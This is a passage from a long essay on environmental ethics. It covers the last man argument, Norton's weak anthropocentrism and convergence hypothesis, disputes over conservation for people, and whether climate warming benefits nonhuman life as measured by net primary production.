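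This reaction may still be a fact about the people who have it and not about the redwood. Many people love trees, but hardly anyone loves traffic lights. The philosopher Stanley Benn described a similar reaction to works of art. He thought that if all humans were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this feeling. Those who do can't explain it by saying that living things have intrinsic value, because paintings aren't alive. They have to give intrinsic value to paintings as well, or admit that they can feel this way about anything people love.

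The philosopher Don Mannison thought that the argument depended too much on such feelings. He asked what we could say to someone who doesn't share them, and pointed out that a survey of how most people respond would not show that they are right. Nearly every thought experiment in moral philosophy has the same difficulty, including those about people, but it is worse here because disagreement is so common. Hill considers intuition "a poor arbiter" of such a controversial question. Philosophers were still disagreeing four decades after Routley's talk, when Peterson and Sandin (2013) criticised the argument in *The last man argument revisited*.

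Lamb's minimum conclusion seems right to me as a matter of logic and is more useful than it sounds.

Many people discover from these examples that they already value parts of nature for their own sake. This doesn't prove that nature has such value, but it is evidence about their motives. Someone who wants the redwood to outlive humanity can't be motivated only by concern for human survival, because in this case no humans survive.

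### Does value need a valuer?

Mannison also held that there are no values in a world without valuers. We judge the last man now, in a world full of people. This may seem to imply that any value his forest has is a human value, and so that only human interests matter.

Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), set out the reasoning behind this conclusion in order to reject it:

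1. The preferences of valuers determine what has value.
2. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
3. Valuers are human beings.
4. So human interests determine what has value.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A woman may want a forest to outlive her even though she will never visit it, and she may give up a holiday to help pay for its protection. If we say she has an "interest" in the forest only because she wants it to survive, then "interest" means no more than "preference", and the conclusion no longer implies that things have value only when they benefit people.

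The third premise is doubtful too. After the last man dies, deer will still look for grass and run from wolves. The philosopher Donald Scherer argued in a 1982 essay, which Attfield reprints, that animals with consistent behaviour of this kind are valuers. If so, a world without people can still contain valuers, unless the last man has killed the animals.

Callicott accepts that value depends on valuers but denies that it has to serve them. In his view, people can be the source of a whale's value and still value the whale for its own sake, much as parents value a child for the child's sake. Philosophers call value with a human source anthropogenic, which is not the same as anthropocentric. Hill later took a similar position. According to the course notes *Thomas Hill, Finding Value in Nature*, he thinks that nature's value depends on human valuing but not on human welfare.

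In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), Callicott argues that some things must have intrinsic value, because a chain of means has to end somewhere. People want money to buy medicine and medicine to get well, and eventually they must reach something they want for itself. This is a good reason to think that people value something intrinsically, but it doesn't show whether forests are among the things they should value this way.

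Rolston thinks people discover nature's value rather than create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his examples, a collector who wipes out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens already in collections. Rolston thinks this is wrong because it destroys genetic possibilities and disrespects the processes that produce living things. On his view, the butterfly would have had the same value even if no human had ever seen one.

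The philosopher Robert Elliot pointed out in 1978 that a valuer and what they value need not exist at the same time. People alive today can value a forest that will stand after the last human being has died, just as someone can care now about what happens after her own death. The case of the last man therefore may not favour Rolston, even though nobody will be left to give the forest value once the man is dead. Lamb agrees that anyone who thinks value comes from valuers needs something like Elliot's point to condemn the last man. Otherwise, a ruined landscape would be no worse than a flourishing one as soon as he died.

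Elliot's solution creates another problem, because the last man has values too, and he may prefer a dead planet. Lamb explains that if people's attitudes create value, and one person loves a wilderness while another hates it, we can say either that it is both valuable and vile, or that it is valuable for one person and vile for the other. On the second option, the last man can defend himself by his own values even if we condemn him by ours.

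Rolston can simply say that the last man is mistaken, but he then has to explain how value can exist without anyone's attitudes and how people come to know about it. The Routleys disliked both positions. They thought treating values as objective features of things would require a special power of intuition, so they tried to develop a third view, which they called "nonjectivism".

The dispute between Callicott and Rolston makes less difference to the last man case than it may seem to. They clearly disagree about whether nature would have value in a universe where no valuer ever exists, but nobody in that universe has to decide what to protect. On Earth, people already value forests, and both philosophers can say that a forest matters for its own sake.

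### From animals to bare rock

Scherer used imaginary planets, which humans know nothing about and will never have contact with or use, to find where value begins. The first, Lifeless, has only rocks, weather and sunlight. Saying that its sun is "good at" heating rocks means only that the rocks heat up quickly. Flora has organisms that feed, grow, reproduce and die, so conditions there can be good or bad *for* something. Fauna also has creatures that move about and respond to what they sense. Scherer concluded that value does not require consciousness, since even Flora's organisms have a good of their own. As with Taylor's oak, though, that alone may not give them moral standing.

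The same method works for the last man thought experiment. If he kills animals, most people will probably object, and sentientism is enough to explain why. If only plants are left and no animal will ever evolve again, people are more likely to disagree about whether destroying them is wrong, and those who still object may do so for different reasons.

Suppose the last person on Earth must destroy either a thousand common spruces or the last ten redwoods. A biocentrist who counts every plant equally should tell him to spare the spruces. Someone who would rather save the redwoods may care about the species, but she may also be impressed by the trees' size and age. We can check by replacing the redwoods with the last ten plants of a drab little weed. If she no longer minds losing the species, her reaction was closer to Moore's love of beauty than to concern for species.

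The example of the last people can also be used to distinguish the value of individual organisms from that of whole ecosystems. A plantation can contain as many living trees as the forest it replaced, so counting plants may show no loss. Routley's complaint that these people had "simplified and largely destroyed all the natural ecosystems" is ecocentric, but it is hard to separate from concern for individual animals because the last people also killed the wild animals.

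The Earth's actual future provides a case with only microbes. As the Sun brightens, microbes may survive for about a billion years after the last plants die, with no prospect of anything larger evolving again. Suppose that a visitor descended from humans, the last of her kind, sterilises the planet before she dies. It is hard to feel much for the individual microbes, since we kill millions of bacteria whenever we clean a bathroom. Killing half of those left on Earth would probably not trouble many people either, but killing the last of them might, because it would end a history of some four billion years. If so, people would be reacting to the end of life on Earth rather than to the death of any particular microbe.

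Bare rock has little that could give it value except beauty and grandeur. Some people would mind if the last man on Earth flattened the Matterhorn, and Moore in 1903 would have agreed with them. But Lamb suspects that even the keenest environmentalist would find it odd to give intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the Earth, which makes up far more of the planet than mountains do.

These are guesses about how people would react, and some readers will react differently. If the guesses are roughly right, they support concern for some of the six things that "the planet" can mean more than for others.

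| Sense of "the planet" | What the last man does | Support for valuing it for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Physical body | Flattens a mountain | Very weak, and mainly for beautiful places |
| Any life at all | Kills the last microbes | Some, though many people may not mind |
| Earth system | Alters the air and oceans without harming any living thing | Almost none |
| Present species and ecosystems | Destroys the last redwoods | Moderate, but beauty may explain part of it |
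| Individual organisms | Kills a deer, or a common spruce | Strong for animals that can feel, weak for plants |
| Conditions people need | Poisons farmland that nobody will use | None |

Another version of the last man case separates valuing the present species from valuing life in general. The last man destroys every forest and reef, knowing that the surviving organisms will evolve into an equally rich set of new species within ten million years. Anyone who cares only that the Earth has plenty of life should think he does little lasting damage. People who still object value something that this recovery would not restore, such as the present species themselves.

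## Whether human interests are enough to justify environmental protection

Someone can reject every version of the last man argument and still want to protect forests and rivers because people need them. Enlightened anthropocentrists think such reasons are enough to justify environmental protection, so environmentalists don't have to settle whether a redwood matters for its own sake. How much protection these reasons support depends on what people need from nature, what they owe to future generations, and what counts as a human interest.

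### What people need

Damage to ecosystems often hurts people directly. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), in *What Is Conservation Science?*, point out that destroying mangroves can raise the death toll from tsunamis and hurricanes, and that clearing mountain forests makes floods worse downstream. They also cite the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, which found that over 50 years people had reduced nature's ability to provide two-thirds of its "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from ecosystems. These include goods such as food and fresh water, as well as erosion and pest control, which are easy to overlook until they fail.

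American environmental law relies heavily on appeals to human interests. In *Unity among Environmentalists?*, Minteer examines the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Its stated purposes include promoting "the health and welfare of man", and it refers to the needs of future generations. The wetlands section of the Clean Water Act covers flood hazards, water supply, recreation and similar matters. Minteer finds nothing in either law to suggest that nature has its own claim to protection, but both laws protect a good deal of it.

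The services an ecosystem provides are a better reason to protect its functions than to protect its species. Kareiva, Marvier and Robert Lalasz give the example of the American chestnut in the Breakthrough Institute's *Conservation in the Anthropocene*. A foreign disease nearly eliminated the tree, which was once dominant in eastern North America, but they describe the forest ecosystem as surprisingly unaffected. If other trees hold the soil and store carbon just as well, someone who cares only about those services has lost very little.

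Trembath claims that technology has made people less dependent on ecosystems. If rich societies need less and less wild nature, their own survival is a weak reason for saving it. He is answering the writer Leigh Phillips, who thinks extinctions are bad mainly because they "might well destroy us". On Trembath's view, that argument gives no reason to protect anything we could live without. Technology won't necessarily protect those things either. Petroleum reduced the demand for whale oil in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth, petroleum-fuelled ships allowed whalers to kill far more whales, partly to make margarine.

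Trembath's evidence covers only the past. A society can do well for a long time while using up its soil or groundwater, and we can't infer from past growth how it will cope when they run short. His argument is also limited to wild species and ecosystems. A rich country with little wildlife still needs a climate in which it can grow food, so cutting emissions may be necessary for human safety even if saving tigers is not.

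### What we owe to future people

The human-centred case is stronger in the long term, because damage that harms people little now may harm them greatly in 500 years. The American philosopher Bryan Norton thought most ethical theories could not explain why such future harm matters. He argued for a different approach in a 1984 paper, which appeared in Spanish as *Ética ambiental y antropocentrismo débil* (Norton, 2019).

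The difficulty comes from a paradox that Derek Parfit described. Suppose a country can either conserve its soil or exhaust it. In a hundred years, ten million people will live there either way, with good lives if it conserves and hard lives if it doesn't. But the choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so hardly anyone alive then under one policy would have existed under the other. The people with hard lives can't say that exhausting the soil made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. If wrongdoing always means making some particular person worse off, exhausting the soil wrongs none of them.

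Parfit's paradox is a much bigger problem for theories based on individual rights or on not harming anyone than it is for utilitarianism. A utilitarian can say that ten million good lives contain more happiness than ten million hard ones, even if they are the lives of different people. Norton's conclusion that no ethic built only on the interests of individuals can guide environmental policy therefore goes too far.

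Norton's own solution is to compare the Earth's resources to a trust fund that a rich man leaves to his descendants. How the family divides the income is a question of fairness between individuals. The trustee has a separate duty to look after the capital, which she can carry out without knowing who will be born. In Norton's analogy, soil, water and forests are part of the capital, so present people have a duty to keep the resource base healthy, though they don't owe it to anyone in particular.

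A real trustee could divide up the capital if every member of the family agreed to have no children. Norton asks whether a whole generation could do the same, sterilising themselves so that they can consume as much as they like. He thinks this would be wrong, because a universe with human consciousness is better than one without it. In this part of his theory, people must protect the environment and keep its resources intact because humanity ought to continue.

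The trust fund analogy leaves open what form the capital should take. Afeissa (2008), in *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism*, describes a school of thought that requires each generation only to pass on as much total capital as it inherited, counting factories and technical knowledge as well as forests. A trustee may sell land and buy shares if the fund is worth as much afterwards. By the same reasoning, we could replace a marsh with a water treatment plant, provided that our descendants got equally clean water and needed nothing else from the marsh. To explain why they should also inherit the marsh, Norton needs a broader idea of what is good for people.

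### Weak anthropocentrism

Norton bases his broader idea on a distinction between felt and considered preferences. A *felt preference* is any desire or need that some specific experience could satisfy, at least for a while. A *considered preference* is one that a person would express after careful thought, including a judgement that it fits a worldview she has good reason to accept. That worldview includes well-supported science as well as moral and aesthetic ideals. Someone may have a felt preference for a new car every year but find, on reflection, that it doesn't fit her ideas about how to live.

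Norton then defines two kinds of anthropocentrism. A theory is strongly anthropocentric if it explains all value by the satisfaction of people's felt preferences. It is weakly anthropocentric if it explains all value either by felt preferences or by the ideals that shape considered ones. The two kinds differ in which *human* values they recognise, and neither has to give other creatures any intrinsic value. These are not the usual meanings, since "weak" often describes a view on which other creatures count a little.

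A strong anthropocentrist in Norton's sense has no way to criticise what people want. If they want to turn a forest into patio furniture, she can only consider how strongly they want it. Norton's weak anthropocentrist can object that the preference violates an ideal, such as living in harmony with nature. She can also point out that contact with wild places changes what people want, often for the better. Norton later called the capacity of wild places to do this *transformative value*. A teenager who would rather have stayed at home may come back from a week in the mountains wanting different things, and a policy based only on her original preferences would not account for why the week was good for her.

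This also gives Norton an answer to the last man argument. A person whose ideal of a good life includes harmony with nature would violate that ideal by wiping out other species, even on his last day. Norton compares this to the Hindu and Jain rules against killing insects, which he thinks express concern for a person's own spiritual development more than for the insects. Many Jains would probably say they care about both.

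Tom Regan objected that an ideal telling us to treat something with care must assume that the thing has value of its own, which is the assumption such ideals are meant to replace. Norton replied that there is a right way to treat a neighbour's horse, but this may be only because the horse matters to the neighbour. This example refutes Regan's general claim, but it helps less with the last man, because nobody else is left for the redwood to matter to. It doesn't explain why killing the last redwood makes his life worse in a way that smashing the last traffic light doesn't. The obvious answer is that something about the redwood is worth respecting.

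Norton also admits that nobody has ever fully worked out their considered preferences, so we have to guess what people would want if they thought everything through. Environmentalists may be too ready to assume that people would want more wilderness. A thoughtful person who has read plenty of ecology might still prefer a comfortable city and a few parks.

### The convergence hypothesis

If human interests include ideals and the needs of distant generations, human-centred and nature-centred views may recommend the same policies. Norton called this the convergence hypothesis. *Conservation and Preservation* (Norton, 1986) gives an early version, which says that what serves the whole range of human values is also good for nature over a long enough time scale. Rolston's *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics* quotes Norton's later, more careful version in full. It says that anyone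 who considers every kind of human value, including those of future people, will choose policies that "can also be accepted" by someone with a consistent and reasonable nature-centred view.

As Minteer explains, Norton predicts that a weak anthropocentrist and a person who believes that nature has intrinsic value will support the same policies if both are consistent. Norton expects this because both people's aims depend on keeping ecosystems working for a very long time. We have to protect a river's ecosystem whether we want the river for our great-grandchildren or for its own sake.

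Wetlands are his best example. Duck hunters and birdwatchers value ducks for different reasons, but both groups campaign for the same wetland protection once they learn how much migrating birds depend on whole networks of marshes.

But another of Norton's examples shows how such agreement can break down. Two people oppose a strip mine in a wilderness, one because she thinks the place is sacred and the other because he hikes there. After they stop the mine, the hiker joins the local chamber of commerce in asking for a larger car park, and his former ally opposes it. Norton would probably say the hiker has taken too narrow a view of human values. Perhaps he has, but a reasonable person who cared about all human values might also want more people to be able to visit.

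A policy that a biocentrist "can accept" may not be the one she would have chosen. Rolston describes how Norton, walking on a Florida beach, met a girl collecting sand dollars. Her mother killed them in bleach, made them into ornaments, and sold the extras for a nickel each. According to Rolston, Norton would tell the girl to put most of them back. Rolston would tell her to put them all back, though he might accept Norton's advice as a great improvement.

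Norton considers the hypothesis an empirical claim that evidence could refute. Such evidence is hard to find, because whenever a human-centred policy turns out to be bad for nature, he can say that its supporters didn't take a broad enough or long enough view. Rolston complains that Norton will "cut all the evidence to fit his paradigm". For the test to be fair, we have to decide what the human interests are before we check whether they favour protection.

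### A fly, a forest and some ducks

The Delhi Sands flower-loving fly lives in southern California, where, by Rolston's account, its protection obstructed a hospital and an industrial development with 20,000 jobs. A state senator said, "I'm for people, not for flies." No one has found much use for the fly. If there were one chance in 100,000 that it would lead to a discovery worth a billion dollars, that chance would be worth about $10,000, far less than the cost of a hospital.

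Norton has a better argument. Afeissa explains that Norton wanted to avoid having to prove the usefulness of each species. We are bad at guessing which species will matter, so a general rule of protecting them all may serve people well even if most turn out to be useless, just as it makes sense to insure a house that will probably never burn down. But people don't buy insurance at any price, and a human-centred rule likewise needs an exception for cases where protection requires a very large sacrifice, such as when protecting a particular fly would block a hospital.

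A biocentrist might make the same exception if she thinks that the fly matters but sick people matter more, and that the hospital can't go anywhere else. So the two views agree about the fly if the cost of saving it is very low or very high. They are most likely to disagree when the cost is in between, such as a few million dollars to move the hospital. The biocentrist can count the fly's own good as a reason to pay, but the weak anthropocentrist needs the benefits to people alone to justify the cost. Norton conceded that human interests and those of other species only "usually converge".

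Forests that people want to farm are a harder case because the people are often poor. Suppose a hectare of forest is worth $200 a year through tourism, clean water and stored carbon, and would be worth $300 as a rice field. Someone who counts only these benefits should clear it. She should keep it if the inspiration it gives present and future visitors is worth another $150 a year, but still clear it if that inspiration is worth only $50. Taking a longer view may strengthen the case for keeping the forest, since wilderness becomes more precious as it becomes scarcer, though food may become scarcer too.

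Rolston gives the real example of Royal Chitwan National Park in Nepal, a refuge for Bengal tigers. In 1991, 8.6 million people lived in the surrounding lowlands, most of them poor. They may cut thatching grass in the park only a few days a year, and the army keeps out poachers and loggers. Local development committees get 30% of the park's income from tourists. Rolston thinks that if the local people could vote on the park, they would get rid of the tigers, and that he could not justify keeping the people out if he didn't believe tigers have intrinsic value.

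An enlightened anthropocentrist can accept more of this than Rolston suggests. One of his arguments for the park is that opening it to farmers would not solve their poverty for long, since its causes lie in unjust institutions. This reasoning doesn't rely on the interests of tigers. But if the land could feed a large number of people permanently, that argument would fail, and only the one about the tigers would remain. Katz and Oechsli (1993) similarly argue in *Moving beyond Anthropocentrism* that if only human interests count, neither utility nor justice can resolve the conflict between preserving the Amazon rainforest and developing it.

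Rolston's most telling example may be lead shot. Ducks need grit to grind their food, so they swallow spent pellets from the bottom of ponds and then die slowly of lead poisoning. The poisoning killed two to three million ducks and geese a year in the United States but had little effect on their total numbers. Steel shot costs slightly more and wears out gun barrels a little faster, and hunters and manufacturers resisted it for decades.

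Norton's reason for expecting convergence doesn't apply here. He expects human-centred and nature-centred views to agree because people and nature both depend on healthy ecosystems, but ducks were not disappearing from these ecosystems. A sentientist would have banned lead shot immediately for the birds' sake. A weak anthropocentrist could say that a decent person wouldn't let animals die in pain to save money on cartridges, but she would then be relying on the same kind of ideal as in the last man case. The convergence hypothesis is much more plausible for wetlands and water pollution than for the treatment of individual animals.

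Philosophers disagree about convergence. Callicott called Norton's prediction "dead wrong", and Westra (1997), in *Why Norton's Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics*, argues that weak anthropocentrism can't resolve difficult cases that an ethic of ecological integrity can. But Norton needs convergence only in most cases. If he is right about nine decisions in ten, campaigners can often leave the philosophy aside, even though human interests would not justify what environmentalists want in the tenth.

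### Can an anthropocentrist love a wolf?

Katie McShane raised a different objection in 2007. She argued that even if the policies always agree, ethics should help us decide how to feel about things as well as what to do about them, and anthropocentrism gets this wrong. She defined anthropocentrism as the view that the non-human world has value only because, and to the extent that, it serves human interests. She argued that we can't love something while thinking of its value in that way.

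Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, replied that he loves wolves, his dog Max and the paintings of Van Gogh, but doesn't believe any of them has value independently of human beings. He has worked to restore wolves' habitat so that future people can love them too. He compared McShane to someone who insists that all human action is selfish and explains away every act of heroism. He said her objection works only against strong anthropocentrism.

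McShane answered in the same journal that the problem affects weak anthropocentrism just as much. She has a point, because Norton's examples confuse two kinds of dependence. A dog's value might depend on people in the sense that nothing would have value if no one valued anything. Someone can believe this and still love the dog, and Callicott believes it about whales. But McShane meant value that depends on *benefit* to people. A father might sincerely say that he loves his daughter, then explain that she matters only because loving her brings the family joy. We might believe that he loves her and still think he has misunderstood why she matters.

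Norton can say either that wolves matter only because of what they do for people, which would make him rather like the father, or that they would matter even if they did nothing for people. The second answer makes better sense of his love for wolves, but it is not anthropocentric by McShane's definition. Norton would reject the choice, since he thinks the division between intrinsic and instrumental value is left over from Descartes's division between mind and matter.

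Motives also have practical effects. Rolston imagines John, who protects whales because he admires them, and Jack, who protects them because he runs a whale-watching boat. They behave the same way until the tourists stop coming. This is a reason to want some people like John around, whatever justifies protecting whales. But John may not always be the more reliable ally, since his admiration could fade, while the need to repay a boat loan could keep Jack committed.

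### The dispute over conservation for people

Conservationists have had a version of this argument too. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé, who helped to found conservation biology, listed the values he thought the field depends on, including that the diversity of life has intrinsic value, regardless of its usefulness. Kareiva, Marvier and Lalasz rejected this as a guide for conservation and wanted to replace protecting "biodiversity for biodiversity's sake" with work on the natural systems that benefit the most people, especially poor people.

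Their main complaints were that the old approach had failed and that it had treated people badly. The number of protected areas rose from under 10,000 in 1950 to over 100,000 in 2009, yet species kept disappearing. Estimates of the number of people displaced by conservation over the previous century range from five million to tens of millions. In 1982 the Ugandan government violently expelled thousands of people to make a park at Mburo. When a new government let them return four years later, they slaughtered the wildlife.

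They also thought conservationists exaggerate how fragile nature is. In a review of 240 studies of ecosystems after deforestation, oil spills and other disturbances, 173 ecosystems, or 72%, had recovered at least partially. That figure includes any degree of recovery, from slight to complete, and more than a quarter of the ecosystems had not recovered at all.

The evidence about evictions is a strong reason for conservationists to change how they work but a weaker reason to change what they value, because someone can believe that gorillas matter for their own sake and also that it is wrong to drive people from their homes. The continuing loss of species does not show that parks have failed, since the losses might have been larger without them. Even the essay's discussion of orangutans fits the older values quite well. Poor Indonesians were killing the apes for meat and bounties, so the essay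 recommended economic development as a means of saving the orangutans.

Soulé replied in a 2013 editorial, *The "New Conservation"*, that a movement whose main goal is human economic welfare may be a worthy humanitarian project but does not deserve to be called conservation. Others attacked the essay's account of its opponents. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity, quoted in Forest Policy Pub's *Conservation in the Real World* (2012), said that criticising environmentalism through Emerson, Thoreau and Muir might have made sense a century earlier. UBC Zoology's ecology blog post *The New Conservation?* (2013) called the essay's vision "partly correct, partly wildly inaccurate".

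Kareiva and Marvier were more conciliatory in their 2012 article. They said they did not want to undermine ethical reasons for conservation, and proposed strategies that do as much as possible for both people and biodiversity. They also said they would call the field environmental science if human health and safety were its only goal. Their disagreement with Soulé is therefore smaller than in the original essay, and is mainly about what to do when one strategy can't serve both people and biodiversity.

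### What people say they value

Kareiva and Marvier also worried that the public was losing interest. They cite a Gallup poll in which Americans chose whether to give priority to protecting the environment, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", or to growth, even if the environment suffers to some extent. The share choosing the environment fell from 61% in September 1984 to 36% in March 2011. But unemployment was high in 2011, and by 2019 the share was above 60% again. The question also doesn't cover people's reasons. Someone who puts the environment first may be thinking of her children's asthma, so the answers show how much people care about the environment but very little about why.

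In surveys, most American adults said that wildlife has intrinsic value, which is evidence against the claim that people care about nature only for the sake of human survival. The surveys don't show that these people would accept large sacrifices for wildlife, or that they don't also care about human needs such as clean water. Norton cites a 1999 paper by Ben Minteer and Robert Manning to support his view that most people are pluralists, who value nature in several ways at once and draw no sharp line between them. If Norton is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether environmentalism "really" rests on one motive.

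The reasons stated in American environmental laws are mostly human-centred, and Minteer thinks the same is true of the mission statements of the major international campaigning groups. An exception is the Rewilding Institute, which wants to restore large wild animals to North America and says it protects species "for their own sake". Legislators who privately love wolves may still write laws about human welfare because such laws get votes more easily. Rolston admits he might do the same in front of Congress and calls it stooping to conquer.

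Conservationists' views seem to be as mixed as the public's. Chris Sandbrook and colleagues surveyed 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries for *The Global Conservation Movement Is Diverse but Not Divided* (2019). They disagreed about how far conservation should serve people, how far it should be led by science and put nature first, and how far it should work with markets. These were separate dimensions, so a person could score highly on more than one, and the respondents did not divide neatly into followers of Kareiva and followers of Soulé. The respondents volunteered to answer an online questionnaire and may not be typical of the profession.

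Some people go further and rank nature above other human beings. In three studies reported in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (2021), Joshua Rottman and colleagues asked a total of 985 participants to rate the moral worth of various people, animals and parts of nature. More than a third rated animals and nature above people from marginalised or stigmatised groups. These participants showed no more moral concern overall than the others, because their greater concern for nature came with less concern for those people.

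This is fairly good evidence that some people's concern for nature doesn't depend on concern for humanity as a whole. It also lends some support to the idea, which Morton found cynical, that people will more readily save the planet than each other, but it is no evidence that they are right to do so. Rottman and colleagues found that those who ranked nature higher were also more inclined to attribute minds to animals and less inclined to attribute them to the people they ranked lower.

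## What follows if other living things count for themselves

Someone who thinks nature matters for its own sake still has to decide what to want for it, because what helps one living thing can harm another. Wolves eat deer, and thriving goats can wipe out an island's rare flowers. Environmentalists can often ignore such conflicts, because some changes, such as clearing a forest, are bad for nearly everything that lives there. But sentientists, biocentrists and ecocentrists sometimes disagree with each other as sharply as any of them disagrees with anthropocentrists. They may differ, for example, on whether global warming is bad for nonhuman life.

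### The case for a warmer, greener world

In *Is Climate Change Morally Good from Non-Anthropocentric Perspectives?*, Svoboda and Haqq-Misra argue that, on some views that value other organisms for their own sake, a warmer world might be better in one important respect, although most environmentalists assume that warming is bad for other species. Many plants grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and warmth helps plants in cold regions. More plant growth means more food for the animals that eat plants.

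Their indicator of how well non-human life is doing is net primary production (NPP). Plants take in carbon through photosynthesis and release some of it again when they respire, which means burning sugar for energy. The formula is:

NPP = GPP − Rp

Svoboda and Haqq-Misra put gross primary production (GPP), all the carbon that plants take in, at about 120 gigatons a year. They put net primary production (NPP), the carbon left after plants release some through respiration (Rp), at about 60. Plants turn this remaining carbon, roughly half of what they take in, into leaves, wood and roots, which feed nearly everything else.

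They call these figures global, but the figures match estimates for land alone. *Global declines in net primary production in the ocean color era* (Silsbe, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic organisms that do most of the ocean's photosynthesis, produce about 57 gigatons more. The older figure for land may also be too low, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plant CO2 uptake rises nearly one third new global estimates* gives a newer estimate of 157 gigatons for GPP on land.

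Svoboda and Haqq-Misra compare three possible futures. In the first, emissions continue and the planet warms. In the second, people cut emissions enough that the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls. In the third, people let carbon dioxide rise but cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of solar radiation management. The particles also scatter sunlight, and plants tend to grow better in scattered light.

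| Future | Carbon dioxide | Temperature | Expected effect on NPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mitigation | Falls | Falls | Decrease |
| Continued warming | Rises | Rises | Increase, though heat may limit it in the tropics |
| Solar radiation management | Rises | Falls | Largest increase |

They connect plant growth to value by arguing that growing well and eating well are good for an organism on any plausible theory of its good. If the flourishing of organisms has moral value, then more of it is better, other things being equal. They think this is hard to deny for anyone who, like Taylor, gives every organism equal worth. Such a person might even have to judge the warmer world better overall, despite the harm to people, because other organisms vastly outnumber us.

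Their argument is about which outcomes are better, not about what people may do to bring them about, so they don't claim that anyone should burn more coal. One can think the world would be better if a miser's money went to the poor without thinking anyone may steal it. They also don't claim that a warmer world would be better once everything that matters, including human suffering, is taken into account. They leave open whether their result is a reason to think better of global warming or worse of non-anthropocentrism.

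One objection is a version of Parfit's paradox. Many of the plants and animals in the warmer world would never have existed in the cooler one, so warming can't have made them better off. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra reply, much as a utilitarian would about people, that one future can be better than another even if different individuals live in it. This reply is convincing when both futures contain the same number of individuals. But some of the extra plant growth would be additional plants, and it is less obvious that adding flourishing individuals improves the world. Few people think a country of 100 million happy citizens is twice as good as a country of 50 million equally happy ones.

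### Would plants really grow more?

Plants need nitrogen as well as carbon, and may run short of it. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra knew that climate models handled nutrients poorly, but expected any limit on growth to be above today's level. Kou-Giesbrecht, Reis Ely and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimated natural biological nitrogen fixation translates to an exaggerated CO2 fertilization effect*, have since compared the models with field measurements of how much nitrogen microbes take from the air. The models had overestimated this supply by more than 50% in natural ecosystems.

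In the uncorrected models, doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level raises photosynthesis in natural ecosystems on land by an average of 38%. The correction lowers this to 23%, with a range of 10 to 33%. Kou-Giesbrecht and colleagues describe the exaggeration as about 11%, which is the difference between the two totals (1.38 and 1.23 times the original level), but the gain itself shrinks by about two-fifths. Farming may reduce it further. In simulations from *Land Cover Changes Cause Increased Losses during Photosynthetic Extremes* (2025), very high emissions increase photosynthesis on land, but average photosynthesis is lower when the model includes changes in land use.

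Net primary production (NPP) in the ocean, by contrast, seems to be falling. Phytoplankton depend on nutrients that rise from deeper water. Warming makes the surface water less dense, so it mixes less with the cold water below and fewer nutrients reach the sunlit layer. Using satellite measurements of the ocean's colour from 1997 to 2022, Silsbe and colleagues found that NPP fell by 7.4%. It declined significantly in 48% of the ocean and rose significantly in only 4%.

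Twenty-five years is a short record, and natural climate cycles affect it. Climate models disagree on whether the ocean's NPP will rise or fall by 2100. Ryan-Keogh, Tagliabue and Thomalla (2025), in *Global decline in net primary production underestimated by climate models*, compared fifteen models with six satellite-based estimates of NPP. Five of the six estimates agreed better with models in which NPP falls. The polar seas may be an exception. Champiot-Bayard, Kwiatkowski and Vancoppenolle (2026), in *Heterogeneous future Arctic Ocean primary productivity changes projected in CMIP6*, report that most projections for the Arctic show an increase.

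A rough calculation suggests that the ocean could cancel the gain on land. Carbon dioxide is already about 50% above its pre-industrial level. If each equal percentage rise has the same effect on photosynthesis, and NPP rises in step with photosynthesis, then much of the 23% gain has already happened and roughly 9% is still to come before carbon dioxide has doubled. That is about 5 gigatons a year on land. A further fall of about 9% in ocean NPP would cancel that gain, and satellites have already recorded a fall most of that size. Emissions that took carbon dioxide well past a doubling would add more growth on land, but they would also warm the ocean more. So it is unclear whether total plant growth would be higher in a warmer future than in a cooler one.

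### Does more growth mean more flourishing?

Even if total growth increases, NPP is a doubtful guide to how well living things are doing. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra rely on it partly because they think it correlates with the amount of living matter. But *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* (2025) notes that NPP is about equal on land and in the sea, while living things hold 470 gigatons of carbon on land and only 6 in the sea. Dividing each stock by its yearly production gives a turnover time of about eight years on land and less than six weeks in the sea. Phytoplankton grow quickly, but something usually eats them within days. If warming makes plants grow faster and die sooner, NPP can rise while the amount of life stays the same.

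Plants can also lose the carbon they gain. According to *Forecasting carbon-risk hotspots ahead of the extreme 2026 El Niño* (2026), tropical vegetation was likely to take in more carbon during this year's El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, but respiration and fires were likely to release even more. For animals, the quality of plant growth matters as well as the amount. Kou-Giesbrecht and colleagues cite evidence that the nitrogen content of leaves has been falling as carbon dioxide rises. Animals need nitrogen to make protein, so a caterpillar with more leaves to eat may not be better fed.

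In the sea, the effects on animals may be larger than those on phytoplankton. When plankton decline, the food chain often gets longer, and each extra step wastes energy. *Gelatinous filter feeders increase ecosystem efficiency* cites a prediction that the total mass of marine animals longer than 10 centimetres will fall by about 5% for each degree of warming.

Carbon dioxide also makes seawater more acidic, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, estimate that acidification has already reduced suitable habitat by 43% for tropical and subtropical coral reefs, by up to 61% for pteropods (small swimming snails) in polar seas, and by 13% for coastal bivalves such as oysters and mussels. Reflective particles would cool the water without making it less acidic, as Svoboda and Haqq-Misra acknowledge,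 so the future they rank highest for plant growth could still be bad for reefs.

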